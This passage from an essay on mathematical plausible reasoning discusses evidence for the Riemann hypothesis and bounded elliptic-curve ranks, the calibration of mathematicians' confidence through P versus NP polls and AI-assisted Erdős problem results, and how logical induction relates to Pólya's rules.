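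*Three Lectures on the Riemann Zeta-Function* includes these proofs among the main evidence, along with partial results about the original function. No zeros lie in a certain region next to the line with real part 1, and zeros far from the line with real part 1/2 are rare. G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros are on the line with real part 1/2, and Brian Conrey proved in 1989 that at least two fifths are. These partial results follow from the hypothesis, so by Pólya's basic pattern they support it, but they are also compatible with a few zeros off the line.

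The spacing of the zeros gives another kind of support. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery conjectured that, compared with points placed at random, pairs of zeros u times the average spacing apart occur with relative frequency

1 − (sin πu / πu)².

The physicist Freeman Dyson recognized this formula from the study of large random matrices, where it describes the spacing of eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches certain vectors). The several hundred million zeros that Andrew Odlyzko computed near the 10²⁰th fit it closely. This suggests that the zeros are eigenvalues of some undiscovered object, and if the object is of the right type, the zeros must all be on the line. But rare zeros off the line would hardly affect these statistics, and Montgomery assumed the Riemann hypothesis when he derived the formula.

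I. J. Good had proposed a weaker axiom for probabilities of unproved statements. In 1968, he and R. F. Churchhouse gave a probabilistic reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis: if the values of the Möbius function μ(n) are modeled as coin flips, the hypothesis is true with probability 1. More precisely, they conjectured that sums of μ(n) over long blocks of N numbers have mean 0 and variance 6N/π².

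Good and Churchhouse computed μ(n) up to 33 million. Their model gives 12,938,405.6 as the expected number of zero values, and the actual number was 12,938,407. This agreement is almost no evidence about the Riemann hypothesis, because an elementary theorem keeps the difference below about √33,000,000, or 5,700, even if the hypothesis is false. The signs of μ(n) are what matter for the hypothesis, and the model fits them poorly. Coin flips would very probably have produced a counterexample to Mertens's conjecture within the range that computers have checked.

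### Ivić's doubts and Farmer's reply

In *On some reasons for doubting the Riemann hypothesis* (2003), Aleksandar Ivić accepted that there were valid reasons for the common belief in the hypothesis but thought that somebody should also state the arguments against it. One of these arguments starts from a near-counterexample that D. H. Lehmer found in 1956. Lehmer studied the real-valued function Z(t), which is zero exactly when the zeta function is zero at 1/2 + it. Near t = 7,005, the graph of Z(t) barely crosses the axis, producing two zeros only 0.038 apart, while the average gap there is 0.90. If the graph had turned back just before reaching the axis, it would have indicated a pair of zeros off the line with real part 1/2.

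In *Currently there are no reasons to doubt the Riemann Hypothesis*, David Farmer (2022) uses random matrix theory to answer arguments like this. The theory compares the zeros near height t with the eigenvalues of a random unitary matrix with about log(t/2π) rows, which is about 7 at Lehmer's near miss and 27 at the end of the verified range. The eigenvalues of a unitary matrix always lie on a circle, so these matrices satisfy their own analogue of the Riemann hypothesis. If they show the same oddity as the zeta function, it is no reason to doubt the hypothesis.

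Lehmer's near miss passes this test. Under the theory, the probability that a gap is shorter than s times the average is about π²s³/9 for small s. Lehmer's gap is 0.042 times the average, so the probability is about 0.00008. There are about 6,700 zeros up to that height, so the expected number of gaps as short as his is about 0.55. Such a near miss is therefore unsurprising even if every zero is on the line.

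Ivić also discusses a function that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn constructed in 1936. It has the same kind of symmetry as the zeta function but has infinitely many zeros off the line, including one at about 0.81 + 85.7i. Symmetry alone therefore does not imply that all the zeros lie on the line. Specialists discount the example because, unlike the zeta function, it cannot be written as a product with one factor for each prime. But nobody has shown how such a product would imply that the zeros lie on the line.

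Ivić's remaining arguments concern how large the zeta function becomes on the line, and the zeros of some related functions. One disproves the hypothesis, but only under an unproved assumption. Philippe Blanc later added a fifth reason. Farmer observes that such arguments generally take the form "It would be surprising if X", so he has to explain why X is not surprising. He explains the large values by what he calls carrier waves. In random matrices, the largest values come from slight fluctuations in the density of eigenvalues over a wide stretch, and this effect emerges only at heights far beyond the reach of computers.

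This reply removes evidence against the hypothesis without adding much in its favour. Farmer seems to recognize this, since he suggests that someone might write a companion paper arguing that there are currently no good reasons to *believe* the hypothesis. Ivić similarly complained of overconfidence among believers in the hypothesis. He had to shorten his original paper partly because of a remark that random matrix methods were "in the process" of proving the hypothesis. He wrote that almost ten years after those methods appeared, a proof seemed as distant as before.

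### How large can a rank be?

The rank of an elliptic curve y² = x³ + Ax + B with rational coefficients is the number of independent rational solutions needed, apart from a finite set, to generate all the others by drawing lines through known ones. For example, the curve y² = x³ − 2 has rank 1, and all its rational solutions can be generated from x = 3, y = 5. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at x = 129/100, y = 383/1000.

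Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. *A heuristic for boundedness of ranks of elliptic curves* (Park, Poonen and colleagues, 2016) traces how opinion changed. In 1950 André Néron considered a limit probable. In 1966 J. W. S. Cassels called a limit implausible, because the theory requires only that a curve of high rank have very large coefficients. Most experts who wrote on the question over the following decades agreed with him.

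Park and colleagues suggest two reasons for the change. Mathematicians had constructed curves of arbitrarily high rank over function fields, where fractions of polynomials replace the rational numbers. The record for curves over the rational numbers also rose every few years. It reached 24 in 2000, and in 2006 Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28.

### A random model that stops at 21

Park and colleagues represent each elliptic curve by a random alternating matrix, a square grid of integers in which each entry is minus its mirror image across the diagonal. They model the curve's rank as the dimension of the matrix's kernel, the set of vectors that the matrix sends to zero. This dimension is usually 0 if the number of rows is even and 1 if it is odd. Choosing an even or odd number of rows with equal probability therefore gives about half the curves rank 0 and the other half rank 1,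 in agreement with earlier conjectures.

A higher rank requires a numerical coincidence. A matrix with two rows has a single free entry a, and its kernel has dimension 2 only if a = 0. If a is a random whole number from −X to X, this happens with probability 1/(2X + 1). How often high ranks occur therefore depends on how the matrices grow with the height H of the curve, which is the larger of |4A³| and |27B²|.

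Poonen (2017) explains in *Heuristics for the arithmetic of elliptic curves* that there are too few theorems about ranks to determine this growth directly. The matrices therefore also model the Shafarevich–Tate group, which describes equations related to the curve that pass every remainder test but have no rational solution. Park and colleagues chose the growth so that the average size of this group agrees with known theorems and conjectures. They then proved that in the model, for r ≥ 1, a curve of height H has rank r or more with probability about H^(−(r−1)/24).

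Up to height H, there are about H^(1/3) choices for A and H^(1/2) for B, which makes H^(20/24) curves. The expected number with rank at least r is therefore about

H^(20/24) × H^(−(r−1)/24) = H^((21−r)/24).

The expected number of elliptic curves with rank at least r grows without limit when r is 20 or less. When r is above 21, the sum of the probabilities over all curves is finite, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the model predicts that only finitely many curves have rank above 21.

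Andrew Granville had proposed a different heuristic, based on the idea that a single curve of high rank would have more whole-number solutions than expected from an entire family of curves. Mark Watkins found that similar ideas also lead to 21. The agreement is encouraging because the two methods seem unrelated. But such heuristics can fail. Karl Rubin and Alice Silverberg had earlier found an argument that would limit the ranks in certain families to 8, but they knew of counterexamples and did not conjecture that ranks are bounded.

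John Voight, one of the model's creators, has since tested it on typical curves. His *Experiments and expectations in computational algebra* (2026) describes a sample of 10,000 curves at each height from 10¹⁰ to 10⁴⁵. A simple version of the model predicts that the share with an even rank of 2 or more falls from 19% to 0.7% over this range. The data follow the prediction if every curve of uncertain rank has the lowest rank the calculations allow. But for about 10% of curves, the calculations do not settle whether the rank is 0 or 2. At the greatest heights, that is about 15 times the share the test is meant to measure.

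There is good evidence that most of these doubtful curves have rank 0. A separate prediction about Shafarevich–Tate groups implies that the rank should be hard to determine for many curves of rank 0. Voight also estimates the rank of individual curves from a sum over primes. For y² = x³ + 979,469x + 631,999,663, the estimate is 4.8 standard deviations from the value expected for rank 2. The log likelihood ratio is 16.9, which favours rank 0 by about 22 million to one. Someone who thought the two ranks equally likely beforehand should have a credence of about 0.99999995 in rank 0. That figure assumes two famous conjectures, one of them a generalized Riemann hypothesis, and a statistical model of the error, so a realistic credence would be lower.

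### Why the record curves did not refute it

In 2024 Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank at least 29. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Elliptic Curve Breaks 18-Year-Old Record* (2024), Klagsbrun saw some hope in it that ranks are unlimited, but noted how much work it had taken to find. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell, working with the AI model Claude, published curves of rank at least 30 and 31. According to MathWorld's *Elliptic Curve Rank*, Elkies and Klagsbrun had independently found one of rank at least 30 in September 2025. *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* (Costa and Lozano-Robledo, 2026) gives the current record as at least 32, by Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li.

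None of these curves contradicts the prediction, which allows finitely many exceptions, but an infinite family of curves with rank at least 22 would. Elkies (2026), in *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I*, reports that the best known infinite family is still the one he announced in 2006, with rank at least 19. A rising record is only weak evidence that ranks are unlimited, because the record would also rise if ranks were bounded, until somebody found the last exception.

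The curves were not a random sample either. As far as Elkies knows, every curve of rank above 24 known before the summer of 2026 came from a single surface, which he had sliced into infinitely many curves of rank at least 17. The new curves of Alpöge and Howell do not belong to the family he used in 2006. The rapid progress of 2026 also suggests that the 18 years without a new record were due to the search methods, which makes that gap weaker evidence that exceptions were running out and that ranks have a limit.

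The records still pose a problem for the model. Elkies objected that the model would not be convincing until someone refined it to predict ranks within families like his. Park and colleagues suggest that a curve in a family that starts at rank 17 should gain s further ranks about as often as an ordinary curve has rank s. Elkies's curve of rank 28 gained 11 ranks in this way. For a curve of its height, about 10¹⁷⁰, the formula gives this a probability of about 10⁻⁷¹, yet he found the curve after searching only millions of candidates.

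The suggestion can still hold because it leaves out an unknown factor, which may grow more slowly than any power of H. At this height log H is about 392, so a factor of (log H)²⁸ would be enough to cancel the 10⁻⁷¹. Such a factor would not change the prediction of 21, which depends on what happens as H tends to infinity. But because the factor is unknown, the model makes no firm prediction about high ranks at any height where people have searched, so it gains little support from not having been refuted there.

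### Function fields and two possible rules

Function fields support the Riemann hypothesis but also supply some of the main evidence for unlimited ranks. Specialists who trust the rank model have to discount that evidence. Their reason is that Douglas Ulmer's 2002 curves of unlimited rank all come from replacing t in y² + xy = x³ − t with higher and higher powers of t, and the rational numbers have nothing like t to replace. Park and colleagues therefore exclude some families when they extend their model to function fields.

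A similar objection applies to the Riemann hypothesis, since Weil's proof also uses geometry that nobody has found for the whole numbers. Specialists still treat that analogy as evidence, perhaps because his theorem covers every curve over a finite field and does not depend on a special construction. An analogy's value as evidence seems to depend on whether the feature that produces the result exists in both settings, which can be hard to judge before anyone has a proof.

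Two rules come close to describing what the specialists did. One is to discount evidence that both hypotheses predict, such as Lehmer's near miss or a new record rank. Applying this rule requires knowing what the rival hypothesis predicts. That is easy for a near miss, but no accepted model describes how the Riemann hypothesis would fail, so people can disagree widely about how strongly twelve trillion zeros support it.

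The other rule is to trust a model that has passed tests it was not built to pass. Random matrix models deserve some trust by this rule because they fit both the spacing of zeros and the shares of curves with low rank. But those tests concern typical zeros and typical curves, whereas a single zero off the line would refute the Riemann hypothesis, and the limit on ranks concerns the rarest curves. Cramér's model described typical gaps between primes well but was probably wrong about the largest ones, so success on typical cases should raise confidence in these two conjectures by less than the close fits suggest.

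## Checking mathematicians' stated confidence against results

Nobody can yet say whether specialists are right to be so confident in the Riemann hypothesis, but we can ask how well mathematicians' confidence has matched the results on other conjectures. Forecasters call this match calibration. If a well-calibrated mathematician gives each of a hundred conjectures a credence of 0.9, about 90 of them should turn out true. Checking calibration requires credences recorded beforehand and enough settled conjectures to compare them with, and both are scarce. The closest thing to a record of credences is a series of polls about one problem.

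### Three polls on P versus NP

William Gasarch has asked computer scientists three times whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. For the first poll (Gasarch 2002), he posted to newsgroups and emailed theorists whose addresses he happened to have. He let people answer in their own words in that poll and in the second, reported in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74* (Gasarch 2012). For the third, reported in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, he used an online form that offered only yes and no.

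| Poll | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Share of all respondents for P ≠ NP | Share among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61 | 9 | 61% | 87% |
| 2012 | 152 | 126 | 12 | 83% | 91% |
| 2019 | 124 | 109 | 15 | 88% | 88% |

The rise from 61% to 88% mostly reflects people's greater willingness to pick a side. The last column hardly changes, while the number of people who answered that they didn't know fell from 22 in 2002 to one in 2012. By 2019, the form left them little choice but to pick a side. *Guess Which Way?* (2024), a blog post, instead treats the rise as growing confidence that P ≠ NP.

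The share of votes for an answer also doesn't measure how confident each voter was. The 109 people who chose P ≠ NP in 2019 might each have been 60% sure or 99.9% sure. Gasarch describes their certainty only in words, but he compares "experts" (people known to have thought seriously about the problem) with everyone else.

| Question (2019) | Experts: yes | Others: yes | Confidence, according to Gasarch |
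|---|---|---|---|
| Is P different from NP? | 99% | 87% | Both groups confident |
| Can fast algorithms that use coin flips do without them (P = BPP)? | 98% | 60% | Only the experts confident |
| Is there a fast way to tell whether two networks are the same (graph isomorphism)? | 70% | 40% | Neither group confident |
| Is there a fast way to factor numbers? | 31% | 35% | Neither group confident |

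The 99% can't be an exact count. For one dissenter to round to 1% of the experts, there would have to be at least 67 experts. That would leave at most 57 other respondents, and the other 14 votes for P = NP would be about a quarter of their votes, but Gasarch's figure is 13%. A group of about nine experts who all chose P ≠ NP would fit better, though Gasarch warns that his percentages are approximate. Still, the experts felt sure where they agreed and unsure where they didn't, which is at least sensible.

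Graph isomorphism shows that it can be hard to tell how a partial result should change a credence. In 2012, 14 of the 21 people who commented on it expected a fast algorithm. László Babai then found one that only just misses the definition of "fast". In 2019, 52 of 108 respondents expected a fast algorithm. The two groups of respondents were different, so this doesn't show that anybody became less confident. But Gasarch points out that Babai's result may be the last step before a fast algorithm, or it may mark the limit, since Babai and others think that current techniques can go no further.

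The third poll also included a question that comes close to measuring credence. It asked respondents to imagine that three eminent theorists knock on their door at 3 a.m., say that somebody has settled P versus NP, and run off without saying which way. Respondents then had to say which way they thought it went. The question was meant for people who believed P ≠ NP, but 17 of the 89 who answered switched to P = NP. Gasarch would have switched too. Switching is consistent with believing P ≠ NP, because a proof of P = NP could be one clever algorithm, while a proof of P ≠ NP seems far off. Someone with a credence of 0.95 in P ≠ NP has odds of 19:1, so she should switch if she thinks a sudden solution is more than 19 times as likely when P = NP as when P ≠ NP. Some respondents said they stayed with P ≠ NP because all three theorists believe it.

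So far, only the forecasts of when a solution will come can be checked against results. Of the 79 people who answered that question directly in 2002, 17 expected a solution before 2020, and none came. Clyde Kruskal kept his original guess of 2036 so that he could "be wrong only once". The share of respondents expecting a solution before 2100 rose from 53% in 2012 to 66% in 2019, which amazed Gasarch, who had seen little or no progress in between.

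Even a perfect poll on P versus NP would be a weak test of calibration. The 124 votes will count as one result, because everyone on the same side will be right or wrong together when the problem is settled.

### Confidence with money behind it

Bets could in principle measure mathematicians' confidence better than their statements do, but they often concern something other than the conjecture. When Vinay Deolalikar announced a proof of P ≠ NP in August 2010, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson promised to add $200,000 of his own money if Deolalikar won the million-dollar Clay prize for it. Aaronson believes that P ≠ NP, but he was betting against this proof, which soon turned out to have serious flaws. The offer doesn't show exactly how confident he was about the proof either, because nobody put up money on the other side. If he gave the proof one chance in a thousand of being right, his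 expected cost was $200.

In 1993 the mathematician Doron Zeilberger imagined a paper from around 2100 whose abstract gives Goldbach's conjecture a probability above 0.99999 and puts the cost of settling it completely at $10 billion. The abstract separates how likely the conjecture is from how much certainty would cost, whereas a bet tends to mix the two. A credence that high is nearly impossible to check, because a perfectly calibrated person would expect fewer than one mistake in 100,000 such statements.

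### What convinces mathematicians

Whether to trust mathematicians' credences depends partly on what they are based on. In *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos argue against the usual view that mathematicians are convinced only by proof. They think some mathematicians are sometimes very confident because of checked examples or another person's word, and some are not fully convinced by proofs they have read. How persuasive evidence is depends on its quality and on the individual, and they find that mathematicians differ a good deal in judging the same argument.

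Students learn to distrust arguments from examples. Weber showed 28 mathematics majors an argument that rested on checked cases, and only one found it fully convincing. Teachers often illustrate the risk with the claim that 1141n² + 1 is never a perfect square, which holds for every positive whole number n below 10²⁵ but fails for some larger n. A number theorist would know the claim is false because she would recognize Pell's equation, which always has solutions when the multiplier (here 1141) is not a square. The example therefore supports learning the theory more than it supports ignoring verified cases.

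Authority affects what mathematicians believe more than the usual view allows. Few mathematicians have read a complete proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which would run to an estimated 10,000 pages, but most accept it. Weber and Mejía-Ramos surveyed 118 American mathematicians, and 72% agreed that it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof was correct because a journal had published it. *The effect of authority on the persuasiveness of mathematical arguments* (Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, 2009) describes three experiments with undergraduates and research mathematicians. In some situations, both groups found an argument more persuasive when it had an expert's name on it. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos argue that the name matters only when the reader is already unsure about the argument's status.

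Heuristic arguments for open conjectures are presumably a case of this kind. If so, the votes in a poll are not independent judgments, and a large majority may reflect the opinions of a few people whom the rest trust. Such trust might be quite reasonable for each voter, but extra voters then add little evidence.

Mathematicians disagree much less about proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether five arguments were proofs. The mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but largely agreed about those that used standard methods. Published proofs do contain gaps, including some that nobody has filled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who formally checked proofs of the four colour theorem, the odd order theorem and the Jordan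 curve theorem found gaps in all three and closed every one. This supports trusting accepted proofs, although three famous theorems are a small and favourable sample.

### Why the historical record misleads

Mathematicians correctly expected Fermat's last theorem and the Poincaré conjecture to be true, but Mertens and Stieltjes were wrong about the Mertens conjecture. *Guess Which Way?* asks whether problems generally turn out the way people guessed, and it starts its list of correct guesses with the four colour theorem. But a list like this can't give a success rate unless somebody chose the conjectures before knowing the outcomes.

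Suppose mathematicians are perfectly calibrated and give a credence of 0.9 to each of 100 conjectures, so that 90 are true and 10 are false. Many kinds of conjecture can be refuted by a single counterexample, so suppose that within some period people refute 3 of the 10 false ones but prove only 9 of the 90 true ones. Only 9 of the 12 settled conjectures, or 75%, are then true, and the mathematicians look overconfident. Now suppose that everyone remembers the 9 proved conjectures, which are now named theorems, but only one of the 3 refuted ones. The remembered record is 9 out of 10, which matches the stated credence only because the bias from forgetting refutations happens to cancel the bias from settling false conjectures at a higher rate.

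### Conjectures settled since 2025

AI systems have recently helped to settle open problems fast enough to provide a new sample of results. Many of these problems come from Paul Erdős, who posed more than a thousand. *Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems 2026) tracks a public database of them. Between September 2025 and 17 October 2026, the number marked resolved rose by 224 to 576, although 54 of those 224 were already solved when they were added to the database. For 313 of the 576, there is a solution in Lean, software that checks proofs step by step. On six occasions, the database's editors changed a problem back to unresolved. Willems's total combines proofs and disproofs and does not separate AI's work from people's.

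The early AI results are a poor sample of hard conjectures. Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) put the number solved with AI help at about 100 by February, at first largely through better literature searches. Shein's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) recalls an October 2025 claim that AI had solved ten Erdős problems, when it had found existing solutions. According to Scientific American, Google's Gemini found that a passing remark in a 1981 paper had solved another by accident. Most of these problems don't test mathematicians' confidence, because hardly anyone had thought about them.

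Others were famous. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls the conjecture simple to explain and mathematically deep. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with formal proofs. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve.

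*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoids that bias by fixing its list of conjectures in advance. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, all important enough that a solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal. An AI system had to prove or disprove each one in Lean. Over all attempts, GPT-6 Astra proved three and disproved two.

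One of the two disproofs settled a question Erdős asked in 1931 about sets of n different whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. The powers of 2 from 1 to 2ⁿ⁻¹ form such a set, and the largest is half of 2ⁿ. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 does slightly better, because its largest number is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had brought this fraction down to 0.22002, and GPT-6 Astra showed that the fraction can be as small as one likes.

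The other disproof concerned infinite networks that are almost two-colourable, meaning that for any n points, deleting very few of the links between them makes them two-colourable. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the permitted number of deletions grows with n. But three colours are enough if that number grows slowly enough. GPT-6 Astra found this in all six attempts, by what look like three different arguments. Adamczewski and Bloom call the argument elementary, so perhaps few people had seriously tried to disprove the conjecture.

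If we count each conjecture as an expectation, three of the five expectations were right. If experts had given each one a credence of 0.9, and the cases are independent, the chance of three or fewer successes would be about 8%. With credences of 0.8, it would be 26%. This is at most weak evidence of overconfidence. The other bias also remains, because these five were the ones Astra could settle. Astra made 172 completed attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures and settled none of them.

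The wording of a conjecture also doesn't always show what people expected. The list includes separate statements that the plane needs exactly 5, exactly 6 and exactly 7 colours if no two points one unit apart may share a colour. At most one of these can be true, so settling the question would disprove at least two of them without anyone having been wrong. The list also includes the claim that one can walk to infinity on Gaussian primes (the primes among complex numbers with whole-number real and imaginary parts) in steps of bounded length. These primes become sparser farther from zero, so a random model predicts that no such walk exists, and a disproof of the claim would confirm that prediction. For an Erdős problem outside the list, an earlier AI system disproved one interpretation of the question and proved another.

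Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 problems on the list had been solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from 722 manuscripts that OpenAI had published that month. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* adds that the release included statistics on the number of attempts, so this time successes can be compared, at least roughly, with attempts.

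It is too early to use most of these results to score anyone's credences. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed them. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal version. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it has revised fourteen others. One manuscript claims that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. If the claim is correct, it verifies a consequence of the Riemann hypothesis and should raise confidence in the hypothesis, but for now any increase has to allow for the chance that the proof is wrong.

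A fairer test would record predictions before the results are known. Paul Christiano has roughly estimated that 80 of the 100 or so open problems in number theory listed on Wikipedia have a probabilistic heuristic argument. About 30 of these arguments come straight from Cramér's model. He estimated another 30 by sampling problems and seeing how often he and his colleagues could find an argument within an hour. The estimate doesn't measure how many of the heuristics are right, but it suggests that there are plenty of predictions to score.

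Some of Bloom's 68 conjectures would suit such a test. One is that only finitely many powers of 2 have no digit 2 in base 3. The known examples are 1, 4 and 256. The number 2ᵏ has about 0.63k digits in base 3, so if its digits behave randomly, the chance of having no 2 is about (2/3)^(0.63k), or 0.77ᵏ. The sum of these chances is finite, and the terms beyond k = 100 add up to less than one in a billion, so by the Borel–Cantelli rule, the conjecture should be true. Another is that finitely many evenly spaced sequences, whose spacings are different odd numbers above 1, can cover all the whole numbers. Christiano lists this among the problems for which he knows no heuristic argument, so a credence in it would have to rest on some other kind of judgment.

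## Testing logical induction against mathematicians' rules

Garrabrant and colleagues begin their paper on logical induction with Zhang's theorem on prime gaps. They ask how much evidence the theorem provides for the twin prime conjecture, and whether anyone can quantify the increase in confidence. Number theorists have working rules for such questions, and logical induction has theorems about credences, so each rule can be compared with the theorems.

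In logical induction, a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. Each day, the method sets a price for a share in every sentence, while a deductive process lists more proved statements. A trader, or betting strategy, exploits the prices if its possible gains grow without bound while its possible losses stay bounded. A gain or loss counts as possible if some assignment of truth values compatible with everything proved so far would produce it. The prices form a logical inductor if they can't be exploited by any polynomial-time trader, one whose running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists. Nearly all its guarantees concern the limit as the number of days goes to infinity.

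### How much the theory takes from Pólya

*Logical Induction* mentions Pólya in one sentence of its survey of earlier work, as one of the first to study explicitly how mathematicians reason plausibly. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) repeat a shortened version of that sentence in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. They draw more on Good and Hacking, on Haim Gaifman's work on probabilities for logical sentences, and on Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. *Logical Induction* also collects 17 requirements from the literature on logical uncertainty, which include calibration and Gaifman inductivity but not analogy or explanation.

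Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that their criterion captures "a portion" of good reasoning about logical facts. A mismatch with Pólya is therefore not a failure by their own standard, but it matters to anyone who hopes the theory formalizes mathematical practice. Huang (2020), in *Elementary Logic in Linear Space*, starts more directly from Pólya and asks where a formal theory could place the guesses, observations and analogies that come before a proof. Huang's proposal differs from logical induction and uses a space in which sentences are vectors that carry amounts of plausibility.

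### Consequences, rivals and analogies

For long sequences of statements, logical inductors reproduce Pólya's basic pattern, in which proving a consequence B of A raises credence in A to P(A)/P(B). Suppose a program can quickly write out pairs (Aₙ, Bₙ) in which Aₙ provably implies Bₙ, and the deductive process settles each Bₙ on a known schedule, well before it settles Aₙ. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's current credence in Aₙ equals the expected value of its later credence, calculated from its current credences, up to an error that vanishes as n grows.

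If Aₙ is now priced at 0.50 and Bₙ at 0.60, there is a 40% chance that Bₙ fails, in which case the price of Aₙ falls to about 0. For the later price to average 0.50 overall, it has to average 0.50/0.60, or about 0.83, when Bₙ is true. The sceptic about twin primes reached this figure after Zhang's theorem. Because it is an average, it is also consistent with Mazur's warning about partial results. The price might end at 0.75 after a proof whose method clearly cannot be extended to Aₙ, and at 0.90 after a proof that others could sharpen.

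Refuting one conjecture can also raise the prices of its rivals. In one of the paper's examples, sentences come in groups of seven, and exactly three in each group are true, though it is hard to tell which. The seven prices in each group come to total about 3. If all seven start at 3/7, or about 0.43, and a proof then refutes one, the other six must average about 0.50. The theorem fixes only the total, so which of the six gain most depends on other evidence.

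None of these guarantees has to hold early on. The conditional price of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B. On day 17, the prices might be 0.12 for "A and B" and 0.01 for B, which would give a conditional price of 12, but the definition caps such values at 1. The guarantees also concern families, and Zhang's theorem and the twin prime conjecture are a single pair, so the theory does not answer the paper's opening question.

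Logical induction can still rule out a way of responding to proofs. If a mathematician never raises her credence in any conjecture when someone proves a consequence of it, and the conjectures eventually get settled, a trader who buys from her after each such proof will profit without limit. Logical induction therefore requires her policy to follow Pólya's pattern, even though no single update violates that requirement.

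A logical inductor also needs repeated cases to learn from analogy. A trader could buy every statement about whole numbers whose counterpart for function fields has been proved, and sell every one whose counterpart is false. If these bets paid off often enough, prices would come to reflect the analogy. But the trader would learn only how often such analogies succeed, which would give it no particular reason to trust Weil's theorem as support for the Riemann hypothesis while discounting Ulmer's curves as support for unlimited ranks. Specialists make that distinction by looking at how each result arises. A trader would need an efficient way to recognize the relevant difference.

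### Betting by a random model

A theorem about logical induction covers the kind of situation in which number theorists use Cramér's model. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if a fraction p of them is true and no polynomial-time method, even one that uses past prices, can pick out an infinite subsequence with a different fraction. If a program can write out the sentences quickly, and each is provable or refutable, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to p.

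For example, let the nth sentence be "the first prime after Ack(n, n) ends in 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, whose values soon become too large to write out in digits. Each sentence is short, and a long enough calculation would settle it. A random model gives each a probability of about 1/4. If no permitted method predicts these digits better, the prices also tend to 1/4.

In both cases, randomness is relative to a class of tests. Number theorists test against the structure they know about, so their class grows whenever someone finds an identity like the one Granville suggested to Pomerance. The theorem's class is fixed in advance and includes every test a trader could carry out in time, whether or not anyone has thought of it. But the theorem assumes that a sequence passes these tests, and nobody has shown that the last digits of these primes do. Cramér's final step, from the random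 set to the primes, also assumes that they pass, and the theorem gives no new reason to think so.

The theorem is also too coarse for much of what number theorists do with random models. One version allows the frequency to change with n, as it does in Cramér's model, but guarantees only that the *difference* between price and frequency tends to 0. Since the density of primes also tends to 0, prices that were always half or twice the right value would satisfy the theorem, as would prices that left out a factor like the 1.32 for twin primes. The Borel–Cantelli rule depends on detail that the theorem misses, since 1/n and 1/n² both tend to 0 but only 1/n has an infinite sum. The logical induction criterion is somewhat stricter than the theorem. It forbids a permanent price of exactly 0 if some of the sentences keep turning out true, because a trader could take the shares for free and wait for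 them to pay out.

The proof also requires feedback, which open conjectures rarely provide. The proof uses a trader that buys shares priced below p and limits its possible losses by never holding more than one unsettled share in total. This trader therefore has to wait for the deductive process to settle earlier sentences before it can buy many more. The process may never settle Goldbach's conjecture, and even if it does, the trader gets only one payment.

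The theorem partly answers the old question of which family of similar statements a claim belongs to. If two families share infinitely many sentences, and a trader can efficiently pick out the shared ones, then the frequencies of true statements in the two families must agree in the long run, because the shared sentences are a permitted subsequence. But Goldbach's conjecture may still belong to one family in which 95% of the statements are true and another in which 60% are, and the theorem does not determine which one to use.

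Correlated cases make calibration hard to judge, in mathematicians' records as well as in logical induction. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a block are either all true or all false, depending on whether some remote digit of π is even, so the right price for each is 0.50. But after a true block, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and if the next block is false, that share falls to 10% or less. A reasoner with ideal prices would therefore look badly calibrated at nearly every inspection. The paper handles this with a weaker definition of pseudorandomness that spaces out the tests, so that earlier results are known before the next prediction. Pólya's failed conjecture about prime factors and the polls on P versus NP both involve such clusters.

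### A trader who believes Cramér

A trader can also bet using a random model. For example, it can calculate each sentence's probability from Cramér's model, then buy when the price is below that probability and sell when it is above. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm gives every efficient trader a budget and sets each day's prices so that the traders' bets, taken together, can gain almost nothing. A trader that wins its bets can place larger ones and so affects prices more.

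Each correction to the model would then appear as traders who used the old version losing money to traders who used the new one. A trader using the uncorrected model would pay too much for claims that n and n + 1 are both prime, and would lose money to one who knew that every second number is even. A trader who allowed for divisibility by every small prime would do better still. After enough bets had been settled, the surviving traders could spend their winnings on shares in the twin prime conjecture, moving its price closer to their estimate.

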